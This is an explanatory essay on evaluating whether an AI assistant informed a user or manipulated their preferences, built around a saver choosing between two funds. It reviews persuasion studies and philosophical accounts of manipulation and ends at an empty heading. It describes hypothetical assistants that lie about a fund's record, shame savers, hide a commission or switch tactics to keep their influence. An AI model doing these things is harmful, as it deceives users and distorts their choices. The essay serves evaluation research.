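# How to Tell Whether an AI Changed a User's Preferences or Informed Them

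## Informing someone and changing what they want

People sometimes change their opinions and choices after talking with an AI system. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest public study of this so far. Researchers at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in the UK argue about political topics with 19 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Participants' attitudes moved by around 10 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with a control group. This is good evidence that the conversations changed attitudes, but anyone judging an AI assistant will also want to know whether people learned something, came to believe something untrue, or came to care about different things.

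A hypothetical saver has to choose between two funds. The steady fund grows slowly and rarely has a losing year, while the risky fund grows faster but loses money more often. The saver prefers the steady fund at first, but prefers the risky one after discussing retirement with an assistant for half an hour.

At least three explanations fit. Suppose the saver used to think that the risky fund had lost money in six of the past ten years, and the assistant said it was three. If three is correct, the saver learned a fact and acted on it. If six is correct, the saver now believes something false. The third possibility is that the fund's record never came up. The assistant may have talked about people who took chances and were glad they did, and the saver still thinks the fund lost money in six of the ten years but now minds that less.

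### Beliefs, weights, preferences and attitudes

A belief is what a person takes to be true, such as how often a fund has lost money. A weight is how much the person cares about one feature of an option, such as safety. A preference is the person's ranking of the options, which depends on both beliefs and weights. When people say that someone "wants different things now", they usually mean that the weights have changed.

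Psychologists draw roughly the same line between beliefs and weights. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) separate cognitive mental states, which concern what the world is like, from conative ones, which concern what it ought to be like. Their definition of preference is broader than a ranking and includes any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. Preference in the narrower sense of a ranking is easier to test, because an evaluator can ask for the ranking or observe a choice.

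Persuasion studies usually measure attitudes, which are stated ratings for or against something. An attitude mixes beliefs and weights in one number. *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023), a study of what people learn from charts, distinguishes beliefs about specific claims from attitudes, which are overall evaluations, and notes that beliefs can change without a broader shift in attitude. For example, the saver could accept that the risky fund had only three losing years and still rate it the same as before.

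### How two different causes produce the same choice

A simple model connects these terms. The value that a person puts on an option is a sum over the option's features, where each feature contributes its weight multiplied by the amount of it that the person believes the option has:

value = (weight of feature 1 × believed amount of feature 1) + (weight of feature 2 × believed amount of feature 2) + …

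The person prefers the option with the highest value.

Say the saver looks at two features, the average yearly return in percent and the number of the past ten years without a loss. They believe that the steady fund returns 3% and had nine loss-free years, and that the risky fund returns 8% and had four. They give each percentage point of return a weight of 0.4 and each loss-free year a weight of 0.6. The steady fund is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.6, and the risky fund 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6. Now change either the belief or the weights:

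| | Weight on return | Weight on loss-free years | Believed loss-free years, risky fund | Value of steady fund | Value of risky fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 0.40 | 0.60 | 4 | 6.60 | 5.60 |
| After, if only the belief changed | 0.40 | 0.60 | 7 | 6.60 | 7.40 |
| After, if only the weights changed | 0.58 | 0.42 | 4 | 5.52 | 6.32 |

In both of the lower rows, the saver switches to the risky fund and favours it by 0.8. An evaluator who asked "How much more do you like the risky fund?" before and after would record the same shift of 1.8 in either case.

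Asking for a separate rating of each fund doesn't help much. The values in the last row differ from those in the row above, but the old weights would also produce the last row's values if the saver had come to believe that the steady fund had 7.2 loss-free years and the risky fund 5.2. There are more unknowns than ratings, so the evaluator has to ask about the beliefs and the weights directly.

Standard decision theory values an act by multiplying how much the person wants each possible outcome by how probable they think it is, then adding the results. *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli's introduction to the philosophy of the subject, gives the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. The student puts the chance of acceptance at 40% and values acceptance at 20, a wasted application at −10, and not applying at 0. Applying is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10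 = 2, so the student applies. If the student lowers their estimate of the chance to 30%, applying is worth −1. Applying is also worth −1 if the estimate stays at 40% but the student minds a wasted application more, valuing it at −15. The student doesn't apply in either case, but a belief changed in the first and a preference changed in the second.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a persuasion game on a sum of this kind. A persuader tries to get a target to pick one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, for instance the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, and the target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each effect. At first, the target doesn't know about some of the effects. In one version, the target was a computer program with fixed weights,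 so only new facts could change its choice. In another, the targets were people with their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The researchers worked out what the program would have chosen given the same facts and the surveyed values. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, persuaded people in 66% of these games, while the program would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 12%. For human persuaders, the figures were 45% and 4%. Moore and colleagues take the gap to mean that persuaders were likely changing how their targets weighed the effects, as well as what they knew about them.

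That seems plausible, but the gap on its own is weak evidence for it. When people played the game with weights the researchers had assigned, the gap for o3 was 49 percentage points, compared with 54 when they used their own values. Some of the gap may come from ties. When two proposals scored the same, the program always kept its first favourite, while a person might well switch to the one the persuader wanted. The survey was also a poor guide to what people wanted. Of 370 completed games with real values, the researchers dropped 224 because the target's choice before any persuasion did not match their surveyed values. Attributing a shift to weights will require a better measure of them than one survey question per attribute.

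### Which changes are a problem

A preference should change when the beliefs it rests on change for good reason. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until they learn which one has won. The person immediately prefers the winning ticket, but what they fundamentally want stays the same. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a derived preference change. A saver who learns the true number of losing years is in the same position. An evaluation that counted every changed choice as a harm would penalise an assistant for giving people useful information.

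A changed weight is not wrong in itself either. What people want changes throughout their lives, mostly without manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They object to using a person's initial state as the standard, because any significant change would then count as harm. Franklin and colleagues likewise distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and preference manipulation. An assistant might ask the saver what the money is for, and the saver might decide on reflection that they had been more cautious than they wanted to be. Or the assistant might shame the saver for being timid. The weight on safety could fall by the same amount in both conversations, and philosophical accounts of manipulation differ on what makes the shaming worse.

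The false belief changes what the saver believes without informing them, and it leaves their weights unchanged, so measuring the weights won't detect it. It still harms the saver. If the risky fund really had six losing years, then by the saver's own weights it is worth 5.6 and the steady fund 6.6, so choosing the risky fund gets them less of what they have always wanted. An evaluator who only sorted shifts into "beliefs" and "weights" would give a lying assistant credit for informing people, so somebody also has to check the assistant's claims against the fund's record.

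Beliefs and weights are harder to separate than the table suggests. Some weights rest on beliefs. The saver may dislike years when the fund loses money only because they expect such years to leave them poorer at 65. If they learn that the fund has time to recover, they will care less about those years, and this is a case of informing even though the weight on a listed feature fell. Whether the change shows up as a belief or a weight depends on which features the evaluator listed. True information can also change what someone wants without giving them a reason to want it. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses their taste for company after a letter truthfully tells them of a death. An assistant could do something similar with a true and vivid story about one lucky investor. So the presence of true information in a conversation doesn't prove that the assistant changed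 the user's preference by informing them.

People's own reports, including the saver's, are weak evidence of whether a system changed them. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them can itself prompt a yes. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 278 people that participants often underestimated how much AI summaries of product reviews had influenced their judgments.

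### What an experiment adds

Even careful measurements of one saver before and after a chat can't show on their own that the assistant caused a change. The saver might have come to like the risky fund more anyway, because markets rose that week or because answering the same questions twice made them think. Change that would have happened without the assistant is called natural drift. Nobody can observe the same saver both with and without the chat, so researchers compare groups.

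A comparison group consists of participants who get something other than the conversation being tested. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies with such groups at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in total, and reported them in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Finance was one of the three subjects covered. Participants first rated a belief from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with a model that had a covert goal, while the comparison group read information cards. Everyone then rated the belief again and faced tasks, one involving money, that tested their willingness to act on it.

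The comparison is only fair if the groups are alike at the start. If savers could choose whether to chat, those who did might be more curious or bolder than the rest, and might have moved towards the risky fund anyway. Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide which group each saver joins. With enough people, the groups will then be similar on average in age, wealth, tolerance for risk and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure.

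Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied a case close to the saver's. They asked 400 employed adults in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two randomly assigned AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their own. The researchers scored every final portfolio on a scale where the conservative recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. On average, people who saw the aggressive recommendation scored 0.37 higher than those who saw the conservative one, so about 37% of the difference in advice carried over into their choices. Because the advice was randomly assigned, it is the only systematic explanation for this gap.

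The 37% doesn't show how the advice influenced participants. Everyone had the same table of past returns and risk grades from the start, and half of the participants saw only recommended percentages, without reasons. They may have inferred that the AI system knew something about the products, which would be a change of belief, or they may have felt free to care less about risk. Random assignment establishes that the advice caused the difference, but telling these explanations apart takes further measurement.

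Studies report the size of an effect in different units. If 30% of the comparison group picks the risky fund and 45% of the chat group does, the effect is 15 percentage points. The same result can be described as a 50% increase in the share of people picking the fund, which sounds more dramatic. For ratings, researchers often use standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and for many kinds of data about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of it. If savers' ratings of the risky fund have a standard deviation of 25 points and the chat group's average is 10 points higher, the effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales, but it doesn't show whether a shift of that size would change what anyone does.

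Any such number is an estimate, since a different sample of participants would have given a somewhat different one. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval, which for the 15-point effect would be roughly 6 to 24 points with 200 savers in each group.

### The order of the tests

An evaluator studying the saver's assistant would start by deciding which kinds of influence count as legitimate, because that determines what is worth measuring. Before the chat, the evaluator asks participants what they believe about each fund and how much they care about each feature, then randomly assigns them to the chat or a comparison group. Afterwards, participants choose a fund and answer the same questions again. The evaluator then asks whether they noticed any influence, since asking earlier would put them on their guard. Days or weeks later, the evaluator gives the delayed-recall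 test, asking participants for their present view, their earlier view and the reasons for any change.

The disclosure test, in which the evaluator reveals any hidden aim or false claim and lets people choose again, must come last for each participant, because any later answer would reflect the disclosure as well as the chat. But waiting can leave people misled for weeks, which is hard to defend, especially if their own money is involved. The evaluator could pick some participants at random for immediate disclosure and delay it for others only if their conversations contained no false claims. This would require checking the transcripts for falsehoods and manipulative tactics before deciding who can wait.

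## What makes an influence on someone's preferences illegitimate

An evaluator can't tell from measurements of beliefs and weights whether the saver became bolder by reflecting or because the assistant shamed them. Most people would object only to the shaming, but philosophers disagree about what makes it objectionable, and their explanations require different evidence. The evaluator has to pick a standard before the chat because they can't collect some of that evidence afterwards, such as how the saver had wanted their feelings about risk to develop.

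Objectionable influence is usually called manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein does the same in *Manipulation* (2025), and points out that a doctor might rightly manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk. This separation suits an evaluator, who can report how an assistant changed people and leave others to decide whether that was acceptable.

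### Accounts that look at the influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as saying that the target isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. The idea is attractive because people who know someone is steering them can discount what they hear, argue back or leave. If the saver's assistant earns a commission on the risky fund and doesn't disclose it, the saver can't do any of these things, even if every fact the assistant mentions is true.

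But some manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, collects examples, including one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that this isn't manipulation. Carroll and colleagues take that position, arguing that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But "coerced" is too strong for the daughter, since her father left her free to go, and "persuaded" makes the episode sound innocent.

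Klenk also objects that if manipulation must succeed in staying hidden, then whether someone acted manipulatively depends on how alert the target was. The natural remedy would then be to train the public to spot tricks rather than to restrain the people who use them. A defender of this view could instead define manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence. That solves this problem, but it doesn't help with the father, who didn't try to hide anything.

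Noggle's own account, from 1996, concerns the state of mind that an influence produces. On this account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. This explains the objection to shaming the saver, since a preference for safety is nothing to be ashamed of. It also covers an assistant that says nothing false but dwells on the risky fund's best years. Sunstein describes a similar case, in which a property company gets tenants to think only about the monthly price when repairs, water and electricity will also cost them a lot.

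Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that illegitimate influence works by causing false beliefs or misplaced emotions. A teenager who begs for a new phone every day for a month may get it without causing either in the parent. In 2025, Noggle extended his account to cover such pressure. He proposed that it gets people to act akratically, meaning against their own better judgement, and that this is a mistake just as a false belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this may not convince everyone. A fairly obvious objection is that a parent who buys the phone may have correctly judged that a quiet house is worth the money, and so may not be acting akratically.

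The account also requires the evaluator to judge whether the emotions an assistant stirs up fit the saver's circumstances, which is hard. The evaluator can check the saver's beliefs against the fund's record, but no record shows how much someone ten years from retirement ought to fear a losing year. Independent financial advisers could rate whether the emotions fit, though they would probably disagree in some cases.

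Klenk locates the fault in the manipulator's carelessness. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if they try to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Two assistants might tell the saver the same story about an investor who sat through a bad decade and recovered. One chose it because it shows why years of losses matter less to people who won't need the money soon, and the other because savers who hear it buy more. Only the second assistant is manipulative, although the transcripts are identical. The father in Barnhill's example is also manipulative if he would have used guilt whether or not it showed his daughter a reason to stay at home.

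An obvious objection is that this covers too much. Few sellers choose their methods to show buyers what reasons they have, so much ordinary commerce would count as manipulation. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, as when parents coax children who are too young to follow an explanation. This position is consistent, but an evaluator who adopts it needs a further standard for deciding which careless influences a bank should stop.

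Klenk's account suggests a useful test, which is whether the designers would have chosen the same method if it had revealed no reasons. For an AI assistant, the evaluator can answer this partly by examining how the developer trained it and which results the training rewarded. The evaluator can also change the facts given to the assistant. If the risky fund's record is made much worse and the assistant still recommends it with the same story, it wasn't using the story to show savers their reasons. Klenk doubted in 2021 that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most could not even represent causes. Today's assistants can explain at length why a fund might suit one person and not another, so it makes more sense to test each system than to rule the possibility out.

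The last of these accounts treats manipulation as a matter of degree. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), the opening chapter of his later book, describes manipulation as influence that fails to respect that capacity. A subliminal message would be an extreme case, and a credit card advertisement that pairs a low introductory rate with pictures of happy shoppers would be a milder one. "Sufficiently" refers to the amount of reflection, not to whether the influence was justified, so police who trick a kidnapper are still manipulating him even if they are right to do so.

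Sunstein mentions a difficulty with his definition, which he credits to Barnhill. People don't deliberate about whether they find a food appetising, and there is nothing wrong with that. Yet someone who used associations or vivid pictures to change such a taste might well be manipulating them. Other cases seem to fit the definition without being manipulative. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may add no information and appeal to fear, and people dress up for a first date to make an impression that one evening can't justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is odd to call either manipulative. Sunstein replies that his definition captures an important set of cases and was never meant to be exhaustive.

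An evaluator who uses reflection as a test has to decide how much is enough. For a pension, a reasonable minimum might be that savers can state the main argument against the fund they chose. Wording also matters, because any description of the facts tilts the choice a little. A surgeon has to say either that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and an assistant has to describe the risky fund as having four loss-free years or six losing ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that deliberately choosing the more persuasive wording can still be manipulative, though some people conclude that it can't be, since some influence is unavoidable. It gives the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but a man who uses the crush to knock a rival for a job out through the closing doors has still done something wrong.

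### Accounts that look at the person

Philosophers of autonomy ask whether a preference is really the person's own, and much of their work applies even where nobody meant to manipulate anyone. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish the craving would not move them to smoke. Franklin and colleagues give the example of someone with racist instincts who wants to be rid of them. On this kind of view, the saver's new boldness is their own if, on reflection, they want it to guide them.

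A thorough manipulator could also change what the saver wants to want. Gerald Dworkin addressed this problem by adding a condition he called procedural independence. The person must endorse the desire, and no influence may have subverted the reflection that led to the endorsement. This seems right, but to apply it an evaluator has to know which influences subvert reflection, and that is what accounts of manipulation were supposed to explain.

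In 1991, John Christman proposed judging a preference by how it formed. It is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention to it, provided that nothing was impairing their ability to reflect. An evaluator could approximate this test by showing savers their transcripts, with notes on why the assistant used each argument, and asking whether they object to any of it. Someone raised to defer to authority might object to nothing. Christman can answer that such an upbringing impaired their reflection, which leads back to Dworkin's difficulty. A stubborn saver might resent learning anything from a machine and disown a good lesson. Perhaps they wouldn't if they were more reasonable, but the evaluator can't find that out by interviewing them.

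Ben Colburn's 2011 account of covert preference change worries about preferences that arose from influences the person is necessarily unaware of, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In Franklin and colleagues' summary, people with such preferences can't correctly understand why they have them. Nobody tricked the fox, so the account covers more than hidden influence by a manipulator. The word "necessarily" excludes preferences whose causes people merely happen not to know. Someone who likes a song because it was on the radio all summer can learn this and still like it, whereas the fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour after noticing where the belief came from. An evaluator can therefore explain the influence to savers and see whether their preference persists, as the disclosure test does. However, a guilt trip may keep working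 after the target understands it, so a preference that persists could still result from manipulation.

Full-information accounts ignore how a preference was formed and compare what people want with what they would want if they knew more. Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) took a person's good to be what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of them would want their actual self to want. These accounts handle the lying assistant from the previous section well, because a saver who learned that the risky fund really had six losing years would go back to the steady one.

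David Sobel objected in 1994 that some of the relevant knowledge comes only from living a certain way, and that no single person could hold all of it at once. Nobody can vividly grasp a sheltered, innocent life while remembering every other kind. Connie Rosati argued a year later that anyone who absorbed it all would be a very different person, whose advice might have no authority over the original person. Franklin and colleagues add that the choice of ideal conditions is open to dispute. Philosophers tend to imagine calm, unhurried reflection, but some people feel that their truest preferences emerge at emotional moments.

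These objections matter less for choosing a fund than for choosing a way of life. An evaluator can give one group of savers a complete and balanced factsheet and see what they choose, without claiming to know what an omniscient saver would want. But the factsheet can't settle whether a saver who already knows the facts *ought* to care less about losses.

### Why approval afterwards is weak proof

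Asking savers whether they are glad they changed can't settle whether the influence was legitimate, because they answer with their new weights. In the earlier example where only the weights changed, switching to the risky fund lowered value for the saver by 1.00 under the old weights and raised it by 0.80 under the new ones. If the saver judges the change by the choice it led to, they will approve of it, whether they changed through reflection or because the assistant shamed them. The same is true of any change of weights large enough to reverse the choice.

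A saver can ask whether the new weights are good ones, but an assistant that changed the weights may also have changed how the saver judges them. For example, someone shamed into taking risks may come to believe that caution is contemptible, and so be glad to have lost it.

Approval is still worth recording, because its absence is informative. Suppose that 95% of savers who changed their preferences through reflection say they are glad, and so do 85% of those the assistant shamed into changing. If an evaluator initially thinks reflection and shaming are equally likely, a saver's approval raises the probability of reflection only from 50% to 53%, while a lack of approval raises the probability of shaming to 75%. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever most people approve of their current preferences regardless of how they formed them. However, after a bad year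 in the markets, many savers will regret buying the risky fund for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

### Asking people how they want to change

Since the changed person is a biased judge, an evaluator can ask the person before the change which changes they would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no causal analysis can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing a person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. They distinguish preferences about which preferences to have from preference-change preferences, which concern how the change happens. The saver might want to become less anxious about losses, and accept facts or practice as the means but not flattery.

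Carroll and colleagues suggest putting such questions to users directly. Facebook, for instance, could ask people how much time they would like to spend on the site next month and have its recommender system take account of the answer. They also suggest asking users afterwards whether they approve of any change. Before the chat, the saver might be asked whether they would like to feel more comfortable with risk, less comfortable or the same, and which methods they would accept from an adviser.

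This is probably the most practical of the standards, since it needs no theory of which preferences are good and the answers come from someone the assistant has not yet influenced. It isn't decisive, though. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but warn that a system bound to respect them could try to change them first. Over months of use, an assistant could teach the saver to wish they were bolder and then make them bolder. An evaluator should therefore keep the answers from before the saver's first conversation and not replace them with later ones. Many people will also say they would like to be braver investors without meaning it much, and Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

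### Hard cases

In another of Klenk's examples, Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans to have children, but she begins to have doubts. The influence isn't hidden from her, because she knows exactly how the targeting works and who profits from it. Accounts that focus on the person fit this case better, because Zaire did her best to ignore the advertisements and may well disown the doubts they gave her. The carelessness account also applies, assuming the marketers didn't care whether the advertisements showed her any reason to become a parent.

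Acquired tastes are a problem for any standard based on reflection. Ashton and Franklin report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Eating them repeatedly might change his taste, but no argument would. The saver could similarly acquire a tolerance for losses by putting a small sum in the risky fund and checking it every three months until the dips stopped hurting. Although this involves little deliberation, it seems entirely legitimate if the saver asked the assistant for help getting used to risk, but not if the assistant arranged it unasked to prepare them for a larger sale. The difference depends on what the saver wanted beforehand and what the assistant was trying to do, and a measurement of weights would show neither.

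Moral arguments can change people's values without giving them new facts. Say the risky fund invests in a company that makes expensive loans to poor people, and the saver has always known this. The assistant asks how they would feel if their sister were one of the borrowers. The saver thinks it over and decides that they do care how the fund makes its money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats appeals to the Golden Rule as hard to condemn, even when they rely more on feeling than on fact. On Sunstein's account, the assistant's question is legitimate because it prompted reflection. On Noggle's, the evaluator has to judge whether the sympathy was appropriate, which means taking a moral position. A full-information account has the most trouble with this case, because the saver already had the facts and so learned nothing that explains the change. Brandt could say that the saver had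 never imagined those facts vividly, but the true story about one lucky investor was vivid too, and it pushed the saver in the other direction.

If a saver says in advance that they don't want moral lectures from a bank, an assistant that lectures them anyway is disregarding their wishes but not necessarily manipulating them. The same is true of a person who keeps offering sound arguments to someone who has asked them to stop. An evaluator should count disregarding a user's wishes and manipulating them as separate faults.

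L. A. Paul's 2014 work on transformative experience describes choices that neither kind of question can settle. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a child. Beforehand, Zaire can't know what being a mother would be like or what she would value as one, so her wishes about her future self are poorly informed. Afterwards she might be delighted, but she would be judging by her changed values. In such cases an evaluator can still check whether an assistant spoke truthfully, disclosed its aim and warned the person that their values might change. Choosing a fund is rarely transformative in this way, but deciding to retire early might be, and an assistant that discusses pensions will be asked about that too.

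### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

AI systems add a complication because they may manipulate people even if nobody designed them to. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on one definition of manipulation for such systems, but they describe four factors that a definition could draw on.

A system has an *incentive* to change people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. One way to check for this is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a developer trains the saver's assistant on sales, the arrows run from its messages to the saver's preferences, then to the purchase, then to the reward. The assistant therefore has an incentive to change those preferences. If experts reward the assistant only for the accuracy of its answers, there is no such path. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the system may never have learned to act on it. Language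 models can also pick up manipulative habits without an incentive, from the text they learn to imitate.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness and hold designers responsible either way. Researchers have no agreed measure of intent, but one promising sign is that a system adapts to keep its influence. If an assistant promotes a risky fund with stories about other investors, an evaluator could have a test user reply that such stories don't persuade them. If the assistant then switches to flattery, and to false urgency when flattery fails, while still recommending the fund, its behaviour looks planned.

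Some philosophers would say that a system without human-like intent can't manipulate anyone, and others speak of "manipulation-like" influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the option of calling a system manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This definition seems the most useful for an evaluation, because the developer's precautions are documented.

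*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, but they leave open what a person must know for influence not to be covert. A saver might know that they are talking to a machine but not know about the commission, or know about the commission but not notice the tactic. An evaluator has to specify which of these facts the person must know before testing awareness.

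To assess *harm*, an evaluator asks whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted as it did. The evaluator must estimate what would have happened otherwise, including any natural drift in the person's preferences. The choice of alternative is partly a value judgement, as the saver might have talked to a human adviser, read a leaflet or done nothing. The evaluator must also decide which weights to use, because the switch to the risky fund was a loss by the saver's old weights and a gain by the new ones.

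A definition that required all four factors would be very hard to satisfy, mostly because it would require intent. Carroll and colleagues point out that without the intent requirement, a system that did something covert and harmful once while trying random actions would count as manipulative. An evaluator can avoid choosing between these definitions by reporting each factor separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Barnhill making a similar suggestion about manipulation in general, that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying what people object to in an influence and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem.

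A defensible standard for the saver's assistant would be that its claims are true and fairly selected, that savers know what it is trying to achieve, and that any change in their weights is of a kind they said beforehand they would accept. A lie would fail the first condition, and open shaming would fail the last for most people. Evaluators who prefer a different standard can apply it to the same study if the researchers collected the observations it needs.

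| Standard | What the evaluator has to observe |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Whether savers knew about the assistant's aim and tactics, or could easily have found out |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Whether savers' beliefs are true, what they paid attention to, and whether their emotions fit their situation |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | How the developer chose or trained the assistant's methods, and whether its arguments change when the facts about the funds change |
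| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Whether the conversation gave savers time and material to deliberate, and whether they can state the case against their choice |
| Endorsement on reflection (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Whether savers want their new weights to guide them, and whether anything impaired their reflection |
| History of the preference (Christman) | Whether savers object to the process after seeing how it worked |
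| Covert preference change (Colburn) | Whether savers can explain their preference correctly, and whether it survives learning the cause |
| Full information (Brandt, Railton) | What savers choose when they have complete and accurate facts |
| Wishes about change (Ashton and Franklin) | Which changes and methods savers said they would accept, recorded before their first conversation |
| Incentive and intent (Carroll and colleagues) | What training rewarded, and whether the assistant switches tactics to reach the same result |
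| Harm (Carroll and colleagues) | How savers fare compared with a stated alternative, by both their old and their new weights |

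## Measuring beliefs and preferences separately

Most of the standards in that table require an evaluator to know whether savers changed their beliefs, their weights or both. A single rating can't show this, so the evaluator needs one set of questions for beliefs and another for weights. The evaluator lists the features that matter for the choice, asks savers to put a number on their belief about each one, and estimates their weights from repeated choices between made-up funds. Savers answer both sets of questions again after the conversation.

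### Asking for beliefs as numbers

The list of features should come from savers and trial conversations as well as the evaluator's idea of what matters about a fund. Suppose the list leaves out fees, and the assistant correctly tells the saver that the steady fund charges more than they thought. The saver switches because of this new belief, but none of the questions cover fees, so the evaluator might conclude that the saver's weights had changed.

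The wording of a question also affects whether it separates beliefs from weights. "Is the risky fund dangerous?" mixes the two, because one saver may say yes because they expect six losing years in ten, and another because they can't bear even two. "In how many of the next ten years do you expect the risky fund to lose money?" measures only a belief. Asking about the past ten years as well helps, because the saver's forecast drives their choice, but the evaluator can look up the correct answer only for the past.

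A saver's best guess also doesn't show how sure they are. Researchers can measure this by giving savers twenty tokens to spread over the possible numbers of losing years, with more tokens on the likelier ones. Someone who expects four losing years but fears eight might leave the chat certain there will be four. Their belief has changed even though their best guess is the same, and the risky fund now looks much safer to them.

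### Estimating weights from choices

Asking savers to rate the importance of safety from 0 to 10 is a poor way to measure the weight they give it. Many people will say that safety and return are both very important, which doesn't show how much of one they would give up for the other. Moore and colleagues used survey questions of roughly this kind, and the answers didn't predict most participants' first choices.

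Market researchers and economists instead use conjoint or discrete-choice tasks, in which participants repeatedly pick one of two or more options whose features are written out. The funds in these tasks are invented and unnamed, and the screen gives each fund's return and number of losing years, so the saver's beliefs about the two real funds shouldn't affect the answers.

In the pairs below, fund A always has the higher return and more losing years than fund B.

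| Extra yearly return of fund A (percentage points) | Extra losing years of fund A (in ten) | Saver's choice before the chat | Saver's choice after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 3 | B | A |
| 2 | 5 | B | B |
| 3 | 2 | A | A |
| 3 | 4 | B | A |
| 3 | 7 | B | B |

Before the chat, the saver accepted two extra losing years for 3 points of return but refused four, so one losing year bothered them as much as losing between 0.75 and 1.5 points. Afterwards, they accepted three losing years for 2 points and refused seven for 3, which puts the figure between 0.43 and 0.67. The weight they put on safety fell by roughly half. More choices like these would narrow both ranges.

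Real people are less consistent than this, especially when two options are almost equally good to them. Researchers therefore usually fit a model in which a better option is only more likely to win. A common version, the logit model, is:

chance of choosing fund A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × net value of A))

The net value is A's value minus B's, and k describes how consistently the person chooses. With k at 1, fund A has a 27% chance of being chosen at a net value of −1 and an 88% chance at +2. Software then searches for the weights and k that make the observed choices most probable. A dozen choices give only a rough estimate for one person, so researchers often estimate everyone's weights together, using the group's pattern to make each person's estimate more stable.

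Choices reveal only the relative sizes of the weights. If the saver came to care twice as much about both return and safety, they would rank every pair of funds as before. The usual solution is to fix the weight on return at 1 and express safety in points of return. A fall in the weight on safety then means that safety matters less *compared with return*, but the choices can't show whether the saver came to care less about safety or more about return. The convention also protects against the common mistake of treating noise in the choices as a change in preferences. Savers who are tired after half an hour of chatting choose more erratically, which shrinks all the raw estimates, but the ratio between them should stay about the same.

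The method assumes that savers accept the numbers on the screen. If the assistant has told them that past losses mean little, they may discount the stated losing years, and the evaluator will mistake this new belief for a smaller weight on losses. To check for this, the evaluator can ask savers afterwards how much they trusted the figures. A few of the choices should also show the real funds' names alongside the stated features. If savers start to favour the risky fund by name even when the stated features favour another, something other than those features is influencing them, such as loyalty to the bank or a wish to be someone who takes risks.

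### Splitting a shift into its parts

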